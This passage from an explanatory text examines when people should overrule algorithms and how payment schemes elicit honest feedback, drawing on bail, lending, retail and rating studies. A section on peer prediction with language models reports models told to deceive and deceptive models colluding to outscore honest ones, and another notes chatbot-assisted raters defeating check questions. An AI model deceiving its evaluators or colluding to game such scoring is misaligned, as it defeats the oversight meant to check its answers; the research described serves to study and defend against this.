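The agency and the worker disagree about any family whose risk is between 30% and 50%. Xu proves that the agency gains by leaving a case to the worker only if the worker's information will always move the risk out of this range. If that information could leave the risk at 40%, the worker might close a case that the agency would want to investigate.

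A better-informed worker can therefore do more harm. Suppose a family has a score of 60%, at which both the worker and the agency would investigate. A worker whose information can only move the score to 55% or 65% will always investigate. A worker with better information, which moves it to 45% or 75%, will close the case half the time, and the agency would have wanted an investigation each time. A worker with even better information, which moves it to 20% or 80%, will make the decisions the agency wants.

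The most accurate algorithm can be the wrong choice. Suppose 30% of families are at serious risk. The agency loses 7 points for a missed case and 3 for an unnecessary investigation, so its threshold for investigating is 30%. The worker visits each family she has to decide about and gets the right impression 80% of the time, whether or not the family is at risk. The agency itself investigates every family with a score of 80%.

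| Algorithm | Scores it gives | Average cost per family |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate available | 15% or 80% | 0.95 |
| None | 30% for everyone | 0.84 |
| Deliberately less accurate | 20% or 80% | 0.73 |

If the low score is 15%, an alarming visit raises the risk to only 41%, so the worker never investigates a low-scoring family and her visits are wasted. If the low score is 20%, an alarming visit raises the risk to exactly 50%, where the worker is indifferent. Xu assumes that she then does what the agency prefers, so she investigates. With no algorithm, an alarming visit raises the risk from 30% to 63%, and she also investigates.

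To raise the low score to 20%, the agency would have to give that score to more than a quarter of the families who should score 80%. The agency would find this hard to defend to a family whose child was harmed. Xu also notes that people who detected a strategic algorithm might stop trusting it. Changing the worker's incentives would be more direct. If a lighter caseload lowered her threshold for acting from 50% to 40%, she would act on an alarming visit even after a score of 15%, and the loss under the most accurate algorithm would be only 0.69.

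Xu concludes that requiring a human in the loop can make decisions worse for some people, and gives the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement as an example. The mathematical result is sound, but it applies to a rule that makes a person decide every case, and human oversight doesn't have to work that way. Xu also suggests that differences in preferences explain why people who use good algorithms often do worse than the algorithms alone. The paper doesn't test this against data, and people may instead misunderstand the predictions or give them too little weight.

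### What changes when the models' assumptions fail

All these results assume that each side knows exactly what the other wants. Suppose the hospital keeps giving 15 or 65 hours because it thinks the ward manager wants 10 extra, when she wants 20. She will say "high" whenever the ward needs more than 20 hours, and the hospital's error will be 0.046 instead of 0.031, still much better than if it ignored her. But if she wants 40 extra, she will always say "high", and the error will be 0.106, which is worse than if it ignored her. So the hospital can use her advice fairly safely if it underestimates her bias slightly, but not if it does so badly.

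Her record gives some evidence. If the hospital were right about her bias and each week's needs were independent, she would say "high" 70% of the time, and ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. But her ward might be busier than others. Xu calls separating a person's bias from their private information a difficult problem for future research. Xu and Dean show that an algorithm can work out a person's fixed leanings from past decisions, but they assume the person has no private information.

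An operator usually has its own data, which can reduce what it learns from an adviser. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an expert's advice may become less informative when the listener also has an unbiased signal about the right answer. Giving the operator more data therefore won't necessarily make up for the adviser's bias.

An adviser who expects to be asked again has a reputation to protect. If the hospital can later see how many hours the ward used, a manager who exaggerates now will have less influence later, which gives her a reason to be honest. But concern for reputation can also make an unbiased adviser less honest. Suppose some managers always exaggerate and the hospital can't yet tell who they are. An unbiased manager whose ward needs 80 hours may say "low" so that the hospital doesn't think she is exaggerating too. She would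 accept a bad decision this week in exchange for more influence later, and the hospital would learn less from her.

Checking can have a much larger effect. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold evidence but can't lie. Suppose the manager has records that prove exactly how many hours the ward needs, and the hospital knows this. If she doesn't show them, the hospital will give her the average number of hours needed by managers who stay silent. Any silent manager who needs more than that would do better by showing her records. As these managers show theirs, the average for the rest falls and more of them have a reason to do the same, until the hospital can assume that anyone who stays silent needs no extra hours.

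Occasional checks can work too, if the hospital penalises lies. Suppose it believes exact requests but checks one in ten, gives only the right number of hours when it checks, and penalises any exaggeration. The most that the manager can gain from lying is $b^2 = 0.01$, and she gains it only in the 90% of cases that the hospital doesn't check. She will do at least as well by telling the truth if the penalty $F$ satisfies

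$$0.1 \times F \ge 0.9 \times 0.01,$$

or $F \ge 0.09$, nine times what she could gain. The hospital would then learn the exact number every time. If it checked one request in ten without any penalty, she would still have the same reason to exaggerate in the other nine, and its average error would fall only from 0.031 to 0.028.

These arguments apply only if the hospital knows what to check or ask for, so they don't help with an omission it has no reason to suspect, such as the nurse's question about help at home.

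## Do decisions improve when people may overrule the system?

Letting the ward manager set her own nursing hours worked in theory because she knew the right number. Field studies test whether people improve software's decisions when they overrule it.

If a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, the override takes effect that day, before anyone has checked the judge's reasons. The case may later enter the software's training data. If the operator records the judge's decision as the right answer, the software will learn to copy the judge's mistakes. Training on outcomes instead runs into the selective labels problem, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released.

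### Why a simple comparison misleads

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. Software scores this risk and recommends jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk.

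The 2023 working paper, which has the same headline results, covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants whom the software would have released, and released 54% of those whom it would have jailed. Defendants released against the software's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with it. The software had identified the first group as riskier, so this gap does not by itself show that the judges' leniency was a mistake. Even a judge who picked out the safest of them perfectly might have produced a similar gap.

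Comparing judges' overall results is no better, because a strict judge releases fewer risky people. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants.

| | Released | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct if the algorithm had released the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 15 people (17%) | 18 people (20%) |
| Strict judge | 60 | 9 people (15%) | 6 people (10%) |

The strict judge has the lower misconduct rate but is worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release, while the lenient judge is better at it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking and differs only in strictness will match its misconduct rate exactly.

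The last column has to be estimated, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers make the estimate by comparing judges. Judges rotate through shifts, so people arrested at the same time are assigned to them almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below a certain cut-off, the misconduct rate is 14% for judges who release 80% and 15% for judges who release 90%. A straight line through these points gives 16% for a judge who releases everyone below the cut-off, as the algorithm would.

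When the researchers left out this step and allowed for every possible behaviour by the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

With this method, Angelova and colleagues estimate that overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, without releasing any more people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

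The judges in this successful minority were similar to the rest in experience, demographics and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data.

A court could not use these results to decide which judges to trust. The average judge had about 610 cases and released about 53 people against the software's advice. With so few releases, a true misconduct rate of 30% could easily appear as anything from 18% to 42%. The researchers say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to rely on, but their estimates of the shares of better and worse judges account for this error.

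The successful judges' advantage may not last either. Judges in this city generally decided before the hearing, from a written report, so much of the information they had and the algorithm lacked was in writing, such as the details of the charge or a note that the defendant was homeless. A better algorithm might be able to use some of it.

### Lenders with a slider

Suppliers often let business customers pay after delivery, which makes the suppliers lenders. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) describes a randomised experiment with 428 such suppliers. All used Credit2B, a service that predicts which customers will pay on time and recommends a credit limit for each.

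On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of the lenders, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. It told them to use their "expertise and private information". The other lenders saw no change but could still depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than people with software alone.

Costello and colleagues report in their 2019 manuscript that late payments over the next two months fell 13% more for lenders with the slider. These lenders did not lend noticeably more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, which suggests they found some customers the model had underrated.

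Lenders with the slider did better than the others only on private companies that had no social media accounts. This is what one would expect if their advantage was private information, because the model had the least data on companies that published nothing.

The slider made payment performance worse among customers that many lenders were competing to supply. But orders rose 68% more at lenders who had the slider than at those who didn't. The lenders with the slider may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, though the data don't show which customers placed the extra orders.

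Random assignment makes this good evidence that the slider improved payments overall. The evidence about types of customer is weaker, because the researchers did not register those comparisons in advance. Two months is also a short time, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

The experiment also shows how an override can distort the data that an operator uses to judge it. A higher credit limit may itself raise the customer's next Credit2B score, so a lender's optimism could appear justified even if the customer was no safer. The researchers therefore relied mainly on scores from Experian, another credit agency, which did not use Credit2B's lending data. Those scores improved by 2 to 3 points more, on a scale of 100, for lenders with the slider.

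*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a more recent experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Lu found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The article comes from Lu's own university. The experiment also compared two ways of using AI advice, so it doesn't by itself show that the officers made better decisions than the AI would have made alone.

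### Store managers and empty shelves

Supermarkets use software to decide how much of each product to order, and usually let store managers change the order. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examined 19,417 combinations of product and store across five shops in one chain. Managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. The researchers conclude that the managers improved the orders by allowing for two factors that the software ignored.

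Overrides this regular are useful feedback even if nobody asks the managers why they made them, because they show the operator what to add to the software. But the study observed managers' choices and did not assign discretion at random, so its evidence of benefit is weaker than the lending experiment's.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a 2022 field experiment, is less favourable to letting people overrule the system. Its abstract reports that managers kept postponing orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not recommend. The abstract attributes such departures to behavioural biases.

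*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* identifies one such bias at a European chain. Suppose a shop stocks 40 loaves and sells out by mid-afternoon, and another 20 customers leave without bread. The manager sees sales of 40. The software extrapolates from the rate of sales before the bread ran out and proposes 60. The manager thinks this is too many, orders 45 and sells out again. Sales are now 45, which seems to confirm that 60 would have been too many.

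The chain's managers reduced 21% of the software's proposed orders for perishable products when the product had run out in the past week, and 15% otherwise. Cuts made after a shortage also raised the chance of another shortage more than other cuts did. In a simulation, a rule that blocked only the cuts made after a shortage led to fewer shortages at little extra inventory cost. The chain did not try the rule in its shops, where managers might have found other ways to reduce orders.

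### Hiring managers and radiologists

Angelova and colleagues also summarise Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers who frequently overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires overall. This suggests that their overrides did not reflect useful knowledge about the applicants. The managers who overrode most might have had the hardest jobs to fill, but that would not explain the result if the jobs were similar.

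In a 2023 study, Agarwal and other researchers found that giving professional radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make them more likely to reach the right decision on average, unless they also had contextual information. This differs from the question about judges because it concerns whether software improves a doctor's decisions, and a doctor who gains nothing from the software could still be better or worse than it. The result does suggest that what people know about a case affects how well they work with software.

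Evidence on medical guidelines, which doctors can also overrule, is mixed too. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and others (2021), who found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. But Finkelstein and others (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do. Doctors have little reason to choose worse care for themselves or their families, so they presumably believe that these departures are right. They may know something that the guidelines leave out, or they may be overconfident.

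### Telling information from bias and private benefit

A single override rarely reveals its cause. Suppose a supplier can sell goods for $10,000 that cost it $8,000, but the software recommends refusing credit because 10% of such customers never pay. The sale is still worth

$$0.9 \times 2{,}000 - 0.1 \times 8{,}000 = \$1{,}000$$

to the supplier on average. A manager who approves it may be serving the company better than software that considers only the risk of default. If the risk were 30%, the company would lose $1,000 on average, but a manager paid a commission on sales would still want to approve. At 10%, the override is the same whether the manager is thinking of the company's profit or the commission. Costello and colleagues could not observe the incentives of the individual lenders, so they could not fully separate these motives.

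Researchers can sometimes tell whether judges are using private information or overreacting by finding a situation in which only one of these explanations predicts a change. One defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime is almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do. Yet after hearing a case in which someone on bail had been arrested for such a crime, the less successful judges became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants. The change had no detectable effect on misconduct among the people they released. Overreaction explains this better than private information does.

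Elections provide a similar test of whether judges act for private benefit. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. A judge's information about defendants is unlikely to change for just those few weeks, so the judges more likely wanted to avoid blame for releasing someone who went on to commit a crime.

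Fear of blame can also make people accept a recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation has some protection if the defendant reoffends. If so, an operator who treats every accepted recommendation as agreement would be training on some decisions that judges made to protect themselves.

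Another method is to compare decision makers with an imitation of them. Angelova and colleagues built an algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the data available to both the judges and the original algorithm. The imitation copied the judges' habits but had no other information. The successful judges made better decisions than their imitation, which suggests that they were using relevant extra information. The less successful judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else influenced them apparently added noise.

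The judges' own accounts were consistent with this. In a survey about setting money bail, the less successful judges gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful ones gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. People may not report their reasons accurately, but the less successful judges are unlikely to have exaggerated the importance of race.

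Reasons that people write down when they make a decision can be evidence of what influenced it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, study small-business loans for which officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. According to *AI-assisted Lending* (2026), a discussion of their paper, they classify the officers' written comments by subject, such as a borrower's business prospects or family support, to look for the kinds of information that matter when an AI is already in use. A comment doesn't prove that the information in it caused the decision, because an officer who already wants to approve a loan can look for a reason afterwards.

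People who feel more confident in a decision are not necessarily better informed. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied counsellors at a European employment agency who could keep or override an algorithm's estimate of a client's risk of long-term unemployment. Counsellors at three of the six job centres also saw which features had most influenced the estimate. They became relatively more confident in their final assessment when the explanation listed features they tended to treat as important themselves, although this gave them no new information about the client. The study covered only six centres and measured confidence, not whether the assessments were right.

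People sometimes override a system because their values differ from the organisation's, not because they have made a mistake or stand to gain. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, show that this can undermine a policy even when the person is allowed to change only a few decisions. Suppose an agency has 100 training places for 1,000 job seekers and lets counsellors change 5% of the software's recommendations. They can change 50, which is enough to take 25 people off the course and put 25 others on it. A quarter of the places could therefore go to people the agency had not meant to prioritise.

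### Should the law require human oversight?

Many laws require that a person be able to overrule government software. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on such oversight.

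Green argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the requirement therefore gives false assurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is supposed to catch its errors, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person.

The bail study supports the first part of this argument, since most judges made the algorithm's decisions worse. The second part depends on whether agencies would have bought the same software without an oversight rule. If they would have, the rule did not cause the harm, although it may have made the purchase easier to defend.

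Defenders of discretion have a good reply, much of which Green sets out himself. Public policies often have vague or conflicting goals, and officials need to respond to circumstances that no rule foresaw. Predicting one outcome doesn't settle how much that outcome should matter in a particular case. The clearest evidence against overrides comes from bail, where the law gives judges a single measurable aim. Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly for this reason, and note that judges may weigh several aims at sentencing, which makes their decisions harder to evaluate. The decisions that are easiest to evaluate may therefore be the ones where discretion looks worst.

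This reply applies to officials who consider each person's circumstances, but a legal right to override doesn't guarantee that they will. In the bail study, hearings generally lasted less than five minutes and judges typically asked the defendant no questions, so they had little chance to learn about the circumstances they had the power to respond to. The study therefore can't show how well judges would do after a proper hearing, but its defendants also didn't get the individual attention that is supposed to justify human oversight.

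Removing overrides would not necessarily remove discretion either. The loan officers who changed customers' recorded debts to get past a cut-off did so because they could not override the software.

Green would still allow government algorithms and human oversight, but he wants agencies to first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. He argues that adding a person doesn't make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights.

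This is a better standard than requiring a person to be present, because a test by the city would have exposed the problem with the bail judges' overrides. But an agency can't test how well its staff oversee an algorithm without letting them use it. A limited trial with random assignment could provide the evidence before the agency adopts the algorithm more widely.

### When overrides helped

The lending experiment provides the best evidence that private information matters, because the same lenders used the same slider for all their customers. The slider helped with companies about which the model had little data and made no detectable difference with better-documented ones. An operator therefore has more reason to allow overrides when staff have information the system lacks.

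The evidence that private gain matters is more mixed. Lenders' payment results got worse where they competed for customers, but the extra sales may have been good for their companies. The judges showed self-interest more clearly before elections, but it made them overrule the algorithm less often. Overrides are easiest to trust when the person making them doesn't benefit from one answer over the other.

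Quick and visible outcomes probably help too, but none of these studies varied how soon people learned the results of their decisions. The lenders could see within about a month whether a customer had paid. The average judge released someone against the software's advice only about once every three weeks, and could never learn whether a jailed defendant would have been safe to release. Quick results alone were not enough for the store managers, who saw their sales almost immediately but could not see the customers who had left without bread.

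## Can payments and checks make honest feedback worth giving?

Taking the median rating stops a rater from gaining by lying, but it gives raters no reason to read carefully, because careless raters earn the same as careful ones. An operator can change this by tying pay, or continued work, to the quality of the feedback, which is easiest when the operator already knows some of the right answers.

### Questions with known answers

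Suppose a contractor compares pairs of long chatbot answers. Choosing without reading saves effort worth $4 per pair, and losing the job would cost the contractor $50. Reading is the better choice if

$$\text{chance of detection} \times 50 \ge 4,$$

so the chance of detection must be at least 8%. To achieve this, the operator can hide check questions among the ordinary pairs and dismiss anyone who gets one wrong. Someone who guesses will pass half of these two-way checks, so 16% of the pairs must be checks. That means about one paid comparison in six tells the operator nothing new about the chatbot.

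The calculation assumes that contractors can't recognise the checks and that careful contractors never fail them. If contractors recognise half of the checks, perhaps because they share lists, the operator needs twice as many. If careful contractors fail 5% of the checks, the necessary share rises only to about 18%, but they would face a 0.9% risk of dismissal on each pair, and about 59% of them would lose their jobs within 100 pairs.

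The operator could instead wait until each contractor has answered 20 checks and dismiss those with fewer than 15 right. Only about 2% of guessers would pass, and a reader who gets 95% of checks right would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing. But if 16% of pairs are checks, it takes 125 pairs to reach 20, and by then a guesser has saved $500 worth of effort, ten times the cost of dismissal. So the operator would also have to withhold pay for the whole batch.

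Contractors who have a chatbot do the comparing are much harder to deter. If the chatbot gets 95% of the checks right, the expected loss would be $0.05 \times 50 = \$2.50$ per pair even if every pair were a check, which is less than the $4 saved. An easy way to write a check is to spoil a good answer, but the AI judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study preferred the original to its spoiled version at least 97% of the time. The operator needs questions that careful people get right and chatbots get wrong, but those are hard to find and may stop working whenever a better chatbot comes out.

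### Paying people by comparison with each other

The operator usually collects feedback because the right answer isn't known. The operator can still compare each person's report with someone else's, but paying people simply for agreeing can reward lying. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows this with an example about product reviews that applies equally well to chatbot answers.

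Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good and half are flawed. Careful readers find a good answer helpful 85% of the time and a flawed one helpful 45% of the time, so they find 65% of all answers helpful. A rater who finds an answer unhelpful should conclude that it is probably flawed. Even so, the next rater has a 54% chance of finding it helpful:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{0.35} \approx 0.54.$$

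If the operator pays for agreement, this rater will do better by reporting "helpful".

Miller and colleagues' solution is peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports. The operator uses one rater's report to forecast another's. The forecast gives "helpful" a 71% chance if the first rater reported "helpful" and a 54% chance if they reported "unhelpful". The operator then pays the first rater the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second rater's actual report. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a person's expected score is highest when the forecast matches what they believe.

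These logarithms are negative, so suppose the operator adds $2 to each payment.

| First rater's report | Payment if the other says "helpful" | Payment if the other says "unhelpful" |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" | $1.66 | $0.76 |
| "Unhelpful" | $1.38 | $1.23 |

A rater who found the answer unhelpful can expect $1.31 for saying so and $1.24 for lying. A rater who found it helpful can expect $1.40 for saying so and $1.33 for lying. Raters don't have to calculate these amounts, as long as they trust the operator to make the forecast properly.

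The reward for effort is much smaller than these amounts suggest. A rater who reports "helpful" without reading can expect $1.34, while one who reads and reports honestly can expect $1.37, a difference of 2.4 cents. Miller and colleagues point out that an operator can scale up the payments to encourage effort. If a rater needs an extra 50 cents to make careful reading worthwhile, the payments must vary about 21 times as much, with almost $19 between the highest and lowest payment for one answer.

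### Collusion and differing beliefs

Honesty is the best choice in this example only if the other raters are honest. If everyone reports "helpful" without reading, each earns $1.66, which is more than an honest group earns. Nobody can then earn more by changing only their own behaviour, a situation economists call an equilibrium. This one is uninformative because the reports don't depend on the answers. Raters who talk to each other could easily agree on it. Making the payments 21 times as variable would also make this agreement 21 times as profitable.

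The scheme also depends on raters sharing the operator's beliefs. A rater who finds an answer unhelpful can expect to earn more by saying so only if she thinks the other rater is less than about 63% likely to find it helpful. The low-income student who wants a chatbot to mention the Pell Grant knows that most users don't need it and will like an answer that leaves it out, so the payments encourage her to report "helpful". Peer prediction rewards information that helps predict other people's reports, so it is a poor way to collect information that only one person has.

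The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes the need for the operator to know the raters' beliefs. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The payment for the answer depends on

$$\log \frac{\text{actual share of people who gave this answer}}{\text{share that the group predicted}},$$

where the predicted share is a geometric average. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than people expected.

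Suppose a large group reads a flawed answer, and 55% find it unhelpful. Readers who found it helpful predict that 29% of the group will call it unhelpful, and the others predict 46%, for an average of about 37.5%. A reader who reports "unhelpful" then scores $\log(0.55/0.375) \approx 0.38$, and one who reports "helpful" scores −0.30. If the answer were good, "unhelpful" would score −0.73 and "helpful" 0.22. A reader who found the answer unhelpful puts the chance that it is flawed at 79%, so she can expect to score 0.15 if she reports honestly and −0.19 if she lies.

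The method works because people treat their own reaction as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who dislikes an answer expects more people to dislike it than the group predicts on average. The original proof assumes a very large group whose members start with the same beliefs, but researchers have since designed versions for yes-or-no questions that need only three people. People can still coordinate, because if everyone says "helpful" and predicts that everyone else will too, no one has a reason to do anything different.

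Another repair, multi-task peer prediction, uses many questions. One simple version rewards two raters for how often they agree about the same chatbot answer, minus how often their reports on different answers match. In the example above, honest raters agree 62.5% of the time on the same answer and match 54.5% of the time on different answers, so they score 8 points. If everyone always says "helpful", both figures are 100% and the score is zero.

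But raters who all consult the same chatbot would agree on every answer. If the chatbot calls 65% of answers helpful, they would score $100 - 54.5 = 45.5$ points, almost six times what honest readers earn. This repair removes the reward for meaningless agreement, but raters can still earn a large reward by using the same shortcut.

### Experiments with people

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports several studies, most of which asked people whether they recognised items such as brand names and scientific terms. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could identify false claims, but the scoring system did not use this information. It still heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and paying people according to their scores made their claims more truthful.

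This is good evidence that the scores can detect a common kind of exaggeration and that people respond to them. The setting was favourable, however, because people already know whether they have heard of a brand, whereas a rater comparing two long answers must first make the effort to form an opinion. The result also doesn't show how people would behave if they could agree on their answers in advance or had much more money at stake.

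### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models instead of people. Several models answer the same question. A separate model then estimates how likely it was that one of them would give the answer it gave, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that wrote the helpful answer scores

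$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer}).$$

If reading the source's answer raises the predicted probability of the target's answer from 10% to 20%, the source scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. An answer that leaves the probability unchanged scores zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the models share the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. They also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, if the groups of answering and predicting models are large and diverse.

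In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it further on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that did the predicting had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

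Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction often worked better when the predicting model was much weaker than the models it scored. They argue that a weak model can't solve the question alone, so it relies more on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer hurts its prediction more. But the results don't change steadily with the predictor's size. For one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, one honest and one told to deceive, a predictor with 360 million parameters scored the honest model higher on 79% of questions. The figure fell to 44%, worse than chance, with a 3-billion-parameter predictor, then rose to 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

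The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method is therefore least reliable in some of the subjects where an operator might most want help judging answers.

Collusion was also a problem. When two or three of four models were deceptive, one predictor scored the deceptive models higher than the honest ones, though a smaller predictor usually still scored the honest models higher. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't cover collusion. The experiments involved no people, so they don't show whether human raters would become more careful or honest if an operator paid them this way.

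### Charging people for their effect on the outcome

Peer prediction pays people for information. When people want different outcomes, another kind of payment scheme charges each person for the harm their report does to everyone else.

Suppose nine people must decide whether a chatbot should mention the Pell Grant. Mentioning it is worth $10 to one student and costs each of the other eight people $1. The total benefit is $2, so the operator includes it. Without the student's report, the operator would have left it out and saved the others $8, so she pays $8. In general, person $i$ pays

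$$\max_a \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a) \; - \; \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*),$$

where $v_j(a)$ is the value that person $j$ reports for outcome $a$, and $a^*$ is the outcome that the operator chooses.

The student can't gain by exaggerating. If the grant information were worth only $6 to her, she could get it included by claiming $10, but she would have to pay $8. The others can't gain by exaggerating either. If one of them claimed that the information cost him $4 instead of $1, it would stay out, but he would pay $3 to avoid a loss of $1. Honesty is best for each person whatever the others report, so nobody has to predict anyone else's behaviour. The theorem that so severely limits strategyproof voting doesn't apply here, because it doesn't allow for payments.

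In 2024, Sun and co-authors proposed payments based on this idea for fine-tuning a language model with several reward models that represent different preferences. The guarantee only protects against one liar at a time, so two people can defeat it together. If two of the eight each claim a loss of $20, the information would stay out even if one of their reports were removed, so neither pays anything.

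The rule also faces practical objections. It requires people to state their preferences in money, and a low-income student may not be able to spare $8 however much she needs the information. Paid raters also expect to receive money rather than pay it. The rule is more plausible for a few companies that share the cost of training a model than for a chatbot's users.

### Giving accurate people more influence

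Some feedback can be checked later, when the facts are known. A navigation app can ask drivers whether a road is congested and then compare their reports with data from sensors in the road. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) uses such delayed checks to decide how much influence each person should have. It adjusts influence instead of paying for each report because small payments to large numbers of mobile users are costly to administer.

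An obvious rule for rewarding accuracy can encourage exaggeration. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 60% chance that a road is congested. The operator gives her a weight of 1 if her reported probability is within 0.2 of the outcome (1 if the road is congested, 0 if it is clear), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If she honestly reports 0.6, she gets 0.5 when the road is congested and 0 when it is clear, an average of 0.3. If she reports 0.8, she gets 1 when it is congested and 0 when it is clear, an average of 0.6.

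Hao and Duan's rule starts everyone with the same weight and reduces it in proportion to the squared error of their reports:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times (1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error}),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how fast weights fall. The driver's expected squared error is 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.28 if she reports 0.8. Squared error is another proper scoring rule, so anyone who wants the highest expected weight should be honest.

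They also prove a limit on the operator's total loss from not knowing in advance who the most accurate person is. With $N$ people and $T$ rounds, the combined forecast has a total squared error that exceeds that person's by at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

The average excess falls slowly towards zero over the rounds. For 50 people and 500 rounds, it could be as high as 0.19 per round, which is large given that someone who always answers 50% has an error of only 0.25. Bringing the limit down to 0.019 takes 50,000 rounds. If the operator updates the weights every week, even 500 rounds take almost ten years. Actual performance can be much better than this worst case. In a simulation with five people and 500 rounds, the most accurate person ended up with more than 90% of the total weight.

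The method tolerates imperfect checks. If the sensors are wrong 5% of the time, a person's best report differs from their true belief by at most 5 percentage points, and the limit on the average excess error rises by 0.1.

Hao and Duan compared their rule with others by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small, old language model, to decide from radio measurements whether a channel was busy. Their rule did best, ahead of the median and a common method that estimates people's reliability from their agreement with the majority. The data came from recorded radio signals, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the rule.

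The main weakness is that the proof assumes people care only about their weight, but Timothy Connor wanted Waze to keep cars off his street. With 50 people and 500 rounds, Hao and Duan's recommended setting reduces the weight of someone who is completely wrong every time by about 8% per round. If rounds were weekly, halving that weight would take eight weeks, and Connor's whole campaign lasted two.

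Scoring by outcomes can also fail when a report influences the outcome. Miller and colleagues give the example of an admissions committee member who can veto an applicant. She can always make her rating match the result by rating the applicant badly.

### Estimating how carefully users choose

Chatbot users provide many comparisons without pay, and they understand their own requests better than a contractor could. But the operator can't insert check questions, because the users write the prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each model half the time.

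They model a careless user as someone who tosses a coin for some of the choices, as Liu and colleagues do for paid raters. Suppose fully attentive users would choose the stronger model 74% of the time, the figure for one pair of models in the study. A user who chooses it 62% of the time is only half as far above 50%, so their estimated attentiveness is $0.12/0.24 = 0.5$. This estimate is rough if the user makes only 50 choices, because someone clicking at random would have about a 6% chance of choosing the stronger model at least 31 times (62%).

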